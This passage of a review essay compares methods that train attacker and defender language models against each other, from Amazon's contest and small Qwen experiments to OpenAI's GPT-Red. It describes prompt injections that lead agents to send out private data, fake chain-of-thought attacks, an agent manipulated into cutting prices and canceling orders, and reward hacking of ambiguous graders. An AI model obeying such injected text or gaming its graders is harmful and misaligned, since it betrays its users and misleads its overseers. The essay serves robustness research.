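The finals addressed this partly by using human experts. Four attackers and four defenders played another automatic tournament, and then eight experts, working in pairs, attacked the defenders by hand and judged the defenders' usefulness. The experts chose the winners after discussing both rounds. Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* reports that its team won the last round before the finals. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, that team then finished second among the defenders, behind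 the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Purdue University won among the attackers. Sahai and colleagues give no scores for the finals, so the experts' success rate against the defenders is unknown.

The Illinois team later turned 1,000 attack conversations from the final tournament into a test set for other models (*PurpCode*, 2025). However, the conversations targeted the team's own defender, and they can't adapt to a different model as a live opponent could.

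### The 2026 contest

Amazon's 2026 contest is closer to an attack-defense contest between people. Under Amazon's published rules, the defending teams' coding assistants first add features to working web applications at the request of simulated users, some of them malicious. The attacking teams' agents then look for flaws in the finished applications and try to exploit them. Automatic tests check whether the new features work, and automatic tests and human reviewers together score the attacks. An attack's score therefore depends on what the agent can do to a running application, which is stronger evidence of a flaw than a warning from a code scanner.

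The new rules also follow the earlier recommendation to involve attacking teams in testing usefulness. Attacking teams build the simulated honest users, and defending teams build the malicious ones that test their rivals' assistants. Teams can change their systems between rounds but not during them.

The competition also has more rounds, which Sahai and colleagues had recommended to even out swings in the rankings. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six rounds from March through August 2026, a final in September and the announcement of the winners in October. Averaging over more rounds reduces the incentive to save an attack for one of them. It doesn't remove that incentive entirely, because a team that reaches the final still benefits from an attack that no defender has trained against.

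## Small-scale experiments that train attacker and defender together

Teams in Amazon's contest could improve their systems only between tournaments. In three published experiments, small language models instead adapted to each other throughout training. Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, Paulus and colleagues built AdvGame, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built AdvGRPO. All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, to resist jailbreaks. It is much smaller and older than today's leading models, but because all three groups started from it, their results are roughly comparable.

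### How the designs differ

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | One, in both roles | Two, updated together | Two, updated in turn |
| Attacker's goal with a harmful request | A harmful answer and no refusal | A helpful answer | A harmful, detailed answer |
| Attacker's goal with a harmless request | A refusal or a harmful answer | An evasive answer | None, since it never handles these |
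| Defender's reason to help with a harmless request | A fixed reward | A win over a less helpful answer | A reward for relevance and detail |

Liu and colleagues used one model for both roles, partly to save memory and partly to let the model find its own blind spots. Paulus and colleagues object that sharing parameters mixes the two goals and may lead the attacker to refuse to write attacks. This happened in Self-RedTeam with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that refuses readily. The Llama attacker refused 25.3 percent of the time, whereas none of the three Qwen attackers refused more than 0.11 percent of the time. With separate models, the developer can avoid the problem by choosing a different attacker. For their own Llama experiments, Paulus and colleagues used a version whose refusal behavior had been removed.

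In AdvGame, the judge picks the better of two answers, and training makes that answer more likely. Paulus and colleagues chose this method because language models are better at ranking two answers than at scoring one. When a request is harmful, the judge prefers an answer that engages with the user and offers safe, related information. Its scoring guide gives a flat refusal only 3 to 5 points out of 10, so refusing everything isn't the best strategy even when every request is harmful.

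AdvGRPO gives the defender equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The attacker rewrites only the harmful ones, so the defender never faces attacks meant to provoke over-refusal. In the other two designs, the attacker also makes harmless requests look suspicious, which gives the defender practice in telling them from harmful ones. Self-RedTeam also sends half of its requests to the defender unchanged, so that the model doesn't forget how to handle plain ones.

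### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

Bullwinkel and colleagues published the comparison below in June 2026. WildJailbreak is a large synthetic collection that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look like jailbreaks. DAN is a set of jailbreaks in which the user asks a model to play a character without rules. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The attack columns show the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, and the last two columns show the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

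| Defender | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | WildJailbreak harmless requests | XSTest harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The Self-RedTeam and AdvGame figures come from the AdvGame paper, whose results for the base model differ from those shown here. Paulus and colleagues found that the same base model gave harmful answers to 69.6 percent of the WildJailbreak attacks and answered 82.4 percent of the harmless XSTest requests. Compared with that 82.4 percent, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame hardly changed XSTest compliance. The apparent drop of about 13 points comes from combining two sets of measurements, so the table doesn't support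 Bullwinkel and colleagues' conclusion that AdvGRPO does better on XSTest.

Comparing each defender with its own group's baseline is fairer. AdvGame reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 88 percent, from 69.6 to 8.5 percent, and the best AdvGRPO defender reduced it by 75 percent, from 85.9 to 21.2 percent. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced it by 43 percent, from 86.4 to 48.9 percent.

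AdvGame and Self-RedTeam also have an advantage on WildJailbreak, because both took all their training requests from its plain parts. AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from elsewhere. The DAN jailbreaks are a better test of unfamiliar attacks, and the two groups' baselines on them are close, at 36.3 and 39.3 percent. AdvGame still did much better than AdvGRPO on them, so its lead probably isn't due only to familiar tests.

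The training method may explain part of the gap. AdvGRPO uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several attempts at the same task and rewards those that beat the group's average. Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO in AdvGame and found the training unstable. That version let through 22.3 percent of WildJailbreak attacks, close to AdvGRPO's 21.2 percent. But Bullwinkel and colleagues trained stably with GRPO, so the method isn't always unstable.

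### How much the learning attacker adds

A defender can improve a great deal against an attacker that isn't rewarded for successful attacks. Paulus and colleagues tested this by training AdvGame's attacker only to write prompts in the right format. They also changed other parts of the design one at a time.

| Version of AdvGame | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 69.6% |
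| Full method | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to succeed | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 30.8% |
| Only the newest models generate training examples | 49.5% |

The attack success rate fell by 61 points with the full method and by 53 without a learning attacker. Co-training therefore accounts for only 8 points of the improvement and mattered less than the choice of judge, although it halved the number of attacks that still worked.

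The largest effect came from how the models generated their training examples. In the full method, the prompts and answers come from copies of the models that use a running average of recent parameters, which makes training less sensitive to the latest update. This resembles fictitious play, but it averages a model's parameters rather than its choices of attack. Averaging doesn't help every method, and in the GRPO version of AdvGame it raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 22.3 to 55.6 percent.

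Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of requests. They also tried adding ordinary conversation examples, because safety training alone made the model worse at open-ended conversation. The last column below shows how often another model preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Conversation win rate |
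|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| Defender alone | 59.4% | 12.4% | 22.9% |
| Self-play | 31.8% | 5.8% | 20.7% |
| Defender alone, with conversation examples | 56.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| Self-play, with conversation examples | 48.9% | 22.2% | 34.9% |

Self-play without the conversation examples produced the safest model, but also the one that was worst at conversation. Adding the examples restored conversation quality but removed much of the safety gain. Among the versions that kept their conversation quality, self-play beat training the defender alone by about eight points on WildJailbreak and did slightly worse on DAN. With a model twice the size, self-play led by 13 points on WildJailbreak, and the DAN results were almost equal.

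When the defenders are equally useful, then, self-play shows an advantage mainly on the collection that supplied its training requests. Even this advantage may not come from mutual adaptation. The defender trained alone seems to have practiced only on requests that no attacker had rewritten. Training against a fixed attacker might have given it some of the same benefit, as it did in AdvGame.

### Why a weak attacker is a problem

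If the attacker starts out too weak, the defender wins almost every exchange and neither side learns much. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this when they started both models without any preparation, and explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. When nearly every attack fails, the attacker's reward stays low and the defender's stays nearly full whatever either model does, so the rewards give them little guidance on how to improve. Weak attackers had a similar effect in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, where they made it safe to leave flaws unpatched.

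To avoid this, Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker by itself before co-training begins. Across three runs of each version, the defender gave harmful answers to an average of 21.8 percent of WildJailbreak attacks with this earlier training and 32.1 percent without it. The results without it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

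Training against a larger attacker also seemed to help the defender resist attacks. Replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 31.7 to 21.2 percent, but it also lowered the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that the defender answered, from 95.6 to 88.8 percent. This may be because AdvGRPO's attacker never disguises harmless requests, so a stronger one trains the defender to refuse more without giving it more practice at recognizing harmless requests, though each result comes from a single run.

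### Do the attackers narrow?

Liu and colleagues found that self-play kept the attacker from relying on one tactic. They took about 250 attacks from late in training and had GPT-4o match each to one of 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks. With self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8 percent. During self-play, a tactic becomes less effective once the defender learns to resist it, which pushes the attacker toward other tactics.

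The self-play attacker still relied on only a few tactics. Three made up 82 percent of its attacks, and five made up 99 percent. In a separate test with a Llama model, a trained attacker's prompts were only about 4 percent more diverse in meaning than the untrained model's. Self-play seems to have done more to preserve the model's existing variety than to add to it.

Despite co-training, AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed to a few ways of presenting a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that control how predictable the attacker's word choices are. One barely changed the variety of its attacks. The other increased it slightly, but the new attacks were mostly variations on the same idea, and the attacker's success rate fell from 83.9 to 73.4 percent. The researchers conclude that the reward favors whatever presentation works reliably and doesn't reward finding others. They suggest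 rewarding new strategies directly.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bullwinkel and colleagues took these detailed measurements from attackers trained against an unchanging GPT-4.1. That setup is close to the solo training that produced a collapse in Self-RedTeam. AdvGRPO's co-training starts with an attacker trained this way, so some of the narrowness may have been there before the defender began to learn.

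Other differences could matter. AdvGRPO gives its attacker instructions that describe an attack strategy and rewards it for following them, which discourages it from trying anything else. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that using several sets of instructions might help, but they didn't test this. AdvGRPO's attacker also has only one job, while Self-RedTeam's must disguise both harmful and harmless requests. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the comparison can't show which of them prevents a collapse.

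It is also unclear how much a narrow attacker harms the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues think AdvGRPO's narrow attacker may explain why its defenders struggled with the DAN jailbreaks, which were unlike their training attacks. But in the AdvGame paper's figures, Self-RedTeam did no better on DAN even though its attacker was more varied. Liu and colleagues measured a 22.2 percent success rate for these attacks on their own 7B defender, close to AdvGRPO's 24.0 percent.

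Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Self-RedTeam in which the model didn't reason privately before acting. Its attacks were the least varied of all the methods they compared, yet its 14B defender gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of WildJailbreak attacks, close to the 27.2 percent with private reasoning and far below the 51.4 percent from training the defender alone. These experiments therefore don't show that varied attacks were the main cause of the defenders' success, though variety may still matter against attackers unlike those in training.

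### Attackers from outside the training

By the end of Self-RedTeam's training, the defender gave harmless answers to nearly all attacks from the attacker trained with it, but outside attackers did much better. Liu and colleagues tested their defenders with X-Teaming, which uses one model to plan an attack and another to carry it out over several messages. X-Teaming succeeded 88 percent of the time against the original 7B model and 80 percent of the time against the trained one.

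This test used 50 harmful goals, so the change amounts to about four goals and could easily be due to chance. The improvement was clearer on a 3B model, where the same attack's success rate fell from 88 to 62 percent. On a 14B model, it fell from 76 to 66 percent. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message per round, so its defender never trained against an attack that builds up over a conversation. AdvGame and the AdvGRPO defenders in the table also trained only against single-message attacks.

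Self-RedTeam did better against new attackers that used a single message. PAIR, an automatic attacker that revises its prompt after each reply, succeeded 30.5 percent of the time against the original 7B model and 18.5 percent against the trained one. For AutoDAN, which improves prompts by selection and recombination, the rate fell from 55.5 to 33.6 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that their defender learned general protection rather than fitting particular attack formats. The PAIR and AutoDAN results support this for single messages, but X-Teaming's 80 percent shows that little of that protection carried over to conversations.

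Paulus and colleagues ran similar tests on both systems' 7B defenders. They included AdvGame's own trained attacker, which made ten attempts per goal and succeeded if any one of them worked. GCG uses access to the model's internals to search for effective strings of characters, which are often unreadable. TAP, like PAIR, writes readable prompts.

| Attacker | Success against base model | Success against Self-RedTeam | Success against AdvGame |
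|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

PAIR and TAP succeeded slightly less often against AdvGame's defender than its training partner did. If the defender had learned only to counter that partner, they should have succeeded far more often, so this is good evidence against narrow mutual exploitation, at least for attacks in readable language. GCG, which produces unreadable attacks, succeeded more than twice as often as any other attacker. AdvGame's training deliberately left out attacks of this kind.

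Self-RedTeam's defender was also tested against AdvGame's attacker, which it had not trained against, much as Lanctot and colleagues paired players from different training runs. The attacker succeeded on 40.9 percent of goals, compared with 55.6 percent against the base model. Self-RedTeam's training helped, but its defender was still far from reliable against an attacker trained elsewhere.

The same method can work much less well on another model. With Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame lowered the success rate of DAN attacks only from 49.3 to 42.0 percent, while the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests the model answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop in answered requests to the Llama attacker, which was worse at writing harmless requests that look suspicious and so gave the defender less practice with them. They suggest adding such requests from other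 sources.

Co-training isn't clearly the best choice for every kind of attack. Two defenses that train without an attacker model, tested on a slightly older Llama model, let at most 1 percent of the DAN attacks succeed. They answered 48.4 and 68.0 percent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, both less than AdvGame. The second defense came within two points of AdvGame on those requests and resisted DAN far better, but it answered only 62.0 percent of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with AdvGame's 88.0 percent.

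### Did the defenders learn to please the judge?

A defender can also score well by learning what its judge overlooks. Paulus and colleagues saw signs of this when AdvGame's judge scored answers separately instead of comparing them. The models' rewards looked better during training, but the finished defender was less safe and less useful in independent tests. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which they read as a warning of reward hacking. In the GRPO version, however, comparing answers made the model safer but less useful, so they used separate scores for that version's main results.

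Bullwinkel and colleagues added fixed rules to stop some ways of fooling their judge, GPT-4.1. For example, the defender gets no reward if it answers an English request mostly in another script, and the attacker gets no reward for a prompt that itself answers the harmful request. Such rules can stop only the tricks their designers have thought of. The team also stops co-training once the attacker's success levels off, because further training could make the defender fit a narrow set of attacks.

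Liu and colleagues respond to the criticism that their defender had merely learned to satisfy its judge, a classifier called WildGuard. They trained another defender with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested both defenders with WildGuard. If the gains came from fitting WildGuard, the new defender should have scored worse. It scored better on eight of 11 measures, tied on one, and was slightly worse on the two that measured compliance with harmless requests. WildGuard's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the gains, although the two classifiers could share some mistakes.

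Separate judges scored the PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming attacks, and the defenders improved against all three. This is stronger evidence than the main tests because both the attackers and the judges were new, but it shows a smaller improvement, especially for the 7B model against X-Teaming.

Finally, Liu and colleagues argue that several test collections, including XSTest and DAN, come with their own labels. These labels reduce the dependence on a judge but don't remove it, because they mark which requests are harmful, and a program still has to decide whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer. On StrongREJECT, one of these collections, the Llama defender's rate of safe answers fell slightly, from 97.1 to 95.8 percent, although Liu and colleagues say the defenders improved on every such test.

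### Programs that evolve against each other

A software game can avoid the problem of an unreliable judge, because running the programs determines the winner. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer. Each tries to make its opponents crash while it keeps running, so every warrior both attacks and defends. The game runs inside the simulator, so it can't affect real systems.

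In this experiment, the language model writes changes to a warrior but doesn't learn. The simulator tests each new version in battle, and a selection method keeps the best warrior found for each type of behavior. Keeping several types prevents the search from settling too early on a single approach. After each round, the best warrior joins the list of opponents, and the goal of the next round is to find a warrior that can beat everyone on the list.

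The method resembles fictitious play, except that each new warrior fights all the earlier ones at once in the same memory. Because the number of opponents keeps growing, each added opponent changes the task less than the one before.

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, each producing a warrior specialized against one opponent. Together, these specialists beat or tied 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one specialist beat only about 28 percent of them. A developer who looked only at the combined result would have greatly overestimated how well a single warrior would do against new opponents.

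Over many rounds against the growing list, individual warriors became better at fighting human-written warriors they hadn't met while evolving. Co-training is supposed to produce this kind of transfer, and the result also fits the theory of training against a population. But the human-written warriors were fixed programs, so the test doesn't show how the evolved warriors would do against someone who studied them and wrote a program to beat them.

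Warriors from separate runs also began to behave more alike as they became more general. Kumar and colleagues compare this to unrelated animals evolving similar eyes because they face the same problem. Convergence can therefore be a sign that players have found a widely useful strategy, whereas the attacker in AdvGRPO narrowed to what worked for its reward. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by counting strategies, so they also have to test the players against opponents they haven't faced.

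Kumar and colleagues suggest applying their method to real cybersecurity, but a real service is harder to evaluate than a Core War battle because it also has to keep working for its users. Even Core War simulations take a lot of computation. The researchers trained a simple predictor to estimate from a warrior's code how well it would do against human-written warriors, and it explained about 46 percent of the variation in results. They propose using better predictors to skip some battles. That would reduce the computation needed for the search, but warriors could evolve to exploit the predictors' errors.

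## Self-play at production scale: OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI has applied co-training to models far larger than those in the small-scale experiments. Its attacker model, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 production models. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

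OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly on prompt injections, and less on jailbreaks, multi-message attacks, and attacks hidden in images. Its opponents included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The company keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that outsiders can't exploit its capabilities.

### How an exercise works

The researchers converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train ordinary abilities, such as searching the web, handling email and writing software, into attack-defense exercises. For example, a defender might be looking up hotel prices for a user. When a search result arrives, the exercise pauses so that GPT-Red can rewrite that one result, but not the user's request or the search tool. GPT-Red's goal might be to make the defender send simulated private data to an outside address.

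GPT-Red receives the user's latest message and the original search result, and it can test drafts of an altered result on the defender before submitting a final version. Programs and language models check that the final version stays within the limits of the exercise, and an invalid attack receives no reward. The defender then continues its task with the altered result.

The defender also has to finish the user's task, and it can fail at that even when it resists the attack. One side's gain therefore isn't always the other's loss, so the convergence proofs for zero-sum games don't cover much of this training.

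An attacker is considerably stronger when it can revise its attacks after seeing how the defender responds. Wallace and colleagues gave a model with no special attack training a fixed number of queries to a defender. The model broke more test cases when it could learn from each response than when it made the same number of separate attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

### Signs of convergence

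To study the training process, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller, controlled experiments with direct prompt injections. The defender, a smaller GPT-5 model, had to follow a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, despite a lower-priority message designed to make it break that instruction. The attacker started as an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse.

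The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training. It dropped whenever the defender learned to resist the current attacks, and the attacker then moved on to new ones. Simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones later. The rise and fall alone isn't evidence of progress, because it would also occur if the attacker and defender kept adapting to each other without improving overall.

Better evidence comes from pairing attackers and defenders saved at different points in training. Later attackers were almost always better than early ones at breaking defenders from any point in the run. The attacker evidently kept what it had learned as it adapted to new defenses, instead of cycling through the same strategies.

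The defender's resistance to attacks from outside the run also rose almost steadily. It ended up more resistant than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could try drafts. But most of these outside attacks came from OpenAI's own automated attackers, which produced five of the six sets of direct prompt injections that Wallace and colleagues describe. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game played by people.

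The fixed attackers in this comparison were also ordinary models that had been instructed, but not trained, to attack. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of a skilled attacker from the benefit of one that learns alongside the defender. AdvGame's results suggest the distinction matters, since its defender made most of its gains even when the attacker didn't learn to succeed.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers without training the defender. These attackers did well mainly against the defender used in training, and they were more likely to settle on one style of attack. Liu and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in Self-RedTeam when the defender didn't learn. Wallace and colleagues mention their result without publishing the data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

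### One defender or many

Updating both sides didn't always prevent diversity collapse. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that adding defenders with different strengths countered this, because the attacker gained more by probing each one's weaknesses than by repeating one attack on all of them.

As a demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. These attacks didn't always work, so the attacker had learned to exploit differences between its opponents. However, none of the nine defenders was learning, so this is evidence for training against varied opponents, not for co-training itself. Wallace and colleagues also say the final GPT-Red produces diverse attacks, but they base this on reading examples and report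 no measurement.

Variety among defenders also matters for the final product, because OpenAI doesn't know in advance which weaknesses its next model will have. An attacker that can examine an unfamiliar model is more useful for training that model than one that relies on a single method.

### Exploiting ambiguous grading

Programs grade many of the direct prompt injections, for example by checking whether the defender's reply contains a secret PIN. This avoids the inconsistency of a language-model grader, but a program can still enforce a badly written rule. In one exercise, the instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

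This is reward hacking by the attacker, and it can also distort what the defender learns. A defender that loses reward for writing Chinese may learn to avoid it whenever a similar rule applies. It would then score better while becoming less useful and no safer.

The same problem affects part of the evidence for GPT-5.6. One of its test sets came from an attacker that specialized in ambiguous instructions and grading. A higher score on that set may mean the model follows instructions better, or only that it has learned how the grader interprets ambiguous ones.

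In an August 2026 addition to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI says it has since improved the grading of these tests to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to hack. Scores from before and after this change aren't strictly comparable.

Attackers could also take shortcuts in the jailbreak exercises. For example, an attacker could supply harmful material and ask the defender to translate it, which would give a real user little new information. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, along with conversations unlike those a real user would write. After inspecting the results, they judge their checks on attacks to be highly effective, but they report no error rate.

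### GPT-Red as an attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the tasks from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. The tasks and goals differed from those GPT-Red had trained on. In its public summary, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human competitors.

Some of this lead comes from being able to test draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even when both had the same number of queries, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

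GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents and canceling another customer's order. In a separate test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

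### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

After training GPT-Red through self-play, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections and added these to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 therefore trained against a fixed attacker that no longer learned from the defender's responses. OpenAI plans for the two sides to adapt over successive releases, with each more robust model helping to train a stronger attacker for the next model.

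The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in how much they have in common with this training.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | What was new | What was familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest held-out sets of attacks | Resisted more than 50% and up to 89%, depending on the set | Stronger attacks, new tasks or a new type of work | The same automated approach to attack |
| GPT-Red in the 2025 competition setting | Under 4% of attempts succeeded | Tasks, and attacks written for this model | The attacker |
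| Recorded human attacks from that competition | Resisted all of them | Attackers and tasks | Nothing obvious, but the attacks couldn't adapt |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9% | Individual attacks | The class of attack |

To create one of the hardest test sets, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset in each area, such as web search, and the entire area of software work by coding agents.

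GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of these attacks, which shows that its training carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but nearly half still succeeded in the worst set. The researchers chose these attacks for their strength, so ordinary attackers would probably succeed less often. The results don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against a skilled attacker with a different approach.

The competition setting was a better test in one respect, because GPT-Red could try draft attacks on GPT-5.6 and adjust to it, but GPT-Red had also written the training attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates of 3.77 percent for Sol, the most capable version of the model, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, the smallest.

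These rates are per attempt, whereas the 84 percent against GPT-5.1 is per scenario, so the two can't be compared directly. An attacker who keeps trying would also have a better than 3.77 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 54 percent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the scenarios that are easiest to break.

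The human attacks came from outside OpenAI's training process, which makes the perfect result more persuasive. The grader recorded one success, but a human reviewer found that this was a grading error. However, the attackers wrote these attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and had no chance to revise them. The attacks had also failed in 87 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, which left limited room for improvement.

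### What the comparison with GPT-5.1 leaves open

The largest improvement was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate a model's private reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this type of attack, and the test attacks came from an attacker that specialized in it. The result is therefore good evidence that OpenAI repaired a known weakness, but little evidence about weaknesses that its attackers haven't found.

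It also doesn't show how much of the repair was due to GPT-Red. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to put high-priority instructions first, but not with attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 came several releases later, and its general abilities and other training also differ. A fair test would compare GPT-5.6 with a copy trained in the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

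Older tests suggest that other changes could have mattered. OpenAI reports that resistance to known attacks arriving through connected services such as email rose from 64.9 percent for GPT-5.1 to 97.1 percent for GPT-5.2. According to the research paper, OpenAI began using attacks from GPT-Red's precursors with GPT-5.2, but according to the company's public summary, it began with GPT-5.3. If the summary is right, none of those attackers contributed to this improvement.

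A model can resist attacks by doing less. OpenAI says in its public summary that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company tested specifically for over-refusal, but it gives no scores.

The improvement didn't extend to every kind of attack. In OpenAI's tests with adaptive jailbreaks over several messages, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The company was still revising these tests and treated the results as provisional. The results are consistent with GPT-Red's limited practice on such attacks and with Self-RedTeam's weak performance against them.

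### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI scaled up the approach further for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.99 percent of direct prompt injections and 99.79 percent of indirect ones in tests with GPT-Red. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives OpenAI's results for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which reached ChatGPT users in October.

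The table converts all the indirect results to attack success rates, averaged over attempts.

| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% |

If OpenAI used the same test throughout, only Astra improved dramatically. GPT-6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna, which serves free users, did slightly worse than its predecessor. Continuing the training approach evidently doesn't improve every model equally.

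An outside test found a smaller improvement for Astra. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate fell to about a third of its previous level, compared with about an eighteenth in OpenAI's own test.

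The two tests use different attacks and count success differently, so the gap between their results has several possible explanations. One is that OpenAI's models have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red. Gray Swan's figure also applies to a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of the protection may come from outside the model. Still, a threefold reduction in the success of another organization's attacks is stronger evidence of general robustness than a near-perfect score against GPT-Red, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

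OpenAI also used held-out attackers to test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. One test used a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In the other, adaptive attackers that differed substantially from those in training tried to jailbreak the model over several messages. Astra improved on earlier models in this second test, but GPT-5.6 Sol had not. OpenAI ran both tests without the additional safeguards that protect the released product.

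OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in its next major release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the models' November system card. The company responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz says partly addressed the problem. Robustness can therefore decline from one model to the next, and developers have to test it again after each round of training.

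### Results from Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has also reported very low attack success rates. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for the company's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 19-scenario test by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Single attempts succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18 percent against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview remained near zero even with 100 attempts.

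Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of more conventional training, in which a model learns to resist attacks written by people, generated by models instructed to attack, or found in real use. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview the same way, co-training with a specialized attacker like GPT-Red isn't the only way to reach very high scores.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published work on defending its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues group it with earlier research that either used attackers without special training or trained them on narrow goals in a few settings.

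One shared test allows a rough comparison of the three companies' models from before GPT-5.6. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a leaderboard from May, lists attack success rates of 10.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI was already training its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors by GPT-5.3, yet attacks succeeded much more often against GPT-5.3-Codex than against Claude Opus 4.6, and only slightly less often than against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

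## New attackers against defenders that were already trained

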